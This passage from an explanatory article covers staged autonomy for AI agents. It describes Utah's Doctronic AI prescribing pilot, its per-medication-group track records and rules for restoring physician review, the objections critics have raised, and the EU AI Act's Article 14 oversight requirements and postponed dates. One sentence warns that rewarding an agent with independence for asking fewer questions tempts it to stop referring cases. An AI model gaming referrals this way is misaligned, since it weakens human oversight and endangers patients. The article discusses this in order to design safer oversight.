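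In Doctronic's pilot, Utah came to require a separate record for each type of action. Originally, the company could qualify to issue renewals without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah now requires 250 within each group of medications. With ten equally common groups, the old rule would have provided only 25 prescriptions per group, which leaves open a failure rate as high as about 11% in each. With 250 per group, the upper limit is 1.2%. The old rule could also have let Doctronic renew rarely prescribed medications without prior review when it had almost no record with them.

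The rules also let Utah restore supervision quickly. After a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. A system that misses a benchmark cannot advance. The state also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a person. Developers of other agents could do the same, because giving an agent more independence for asking fewer questions creates an incentive for it not to ask.

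### Objections to loosening supervision at all

Some people object to these pilots, or to any such reduction in supervision. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), noting that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. The state kept the pilot running but has since consulted a working group from the board on new proposals.

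Other critics accept AI prescribing but want stronger evidence first. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want standards comparable to those for human doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. This is a fair objection to relying on a short track record alone, because a doctor's training covers many situations that may never come up in 500 routine cases. An agent would need a clean record on ordinary cases and deliberate tests on rare and dangerous ones.

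Sara Gerke, a law professor, raised a legal objection. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review, a question that a good safety record wouldn't settle.

The broadest objection is that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all, which Feng and colleagues cite but do not adopt. The arithmetic supports this objection when the possible harm is severe and irreversible, because an agent cannot realistically build a record long enough to justify independence. The objection is less convincing for routine, reversible work. Reviewing everything would also bring back approval fatigue.

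### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
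- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so it allows live monitoring and giving an agent independence in stages. But an agent that nobody could interrupt would not comply. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features: at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Article 14 does not specify how long an agent must run without problems before oversight can be reduced.

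Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its use. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that tidies branches would not normally be covered, but the same model could be if a company used it to rank job applicants. The Act also covers AI in certain regulated products.

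These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry association.
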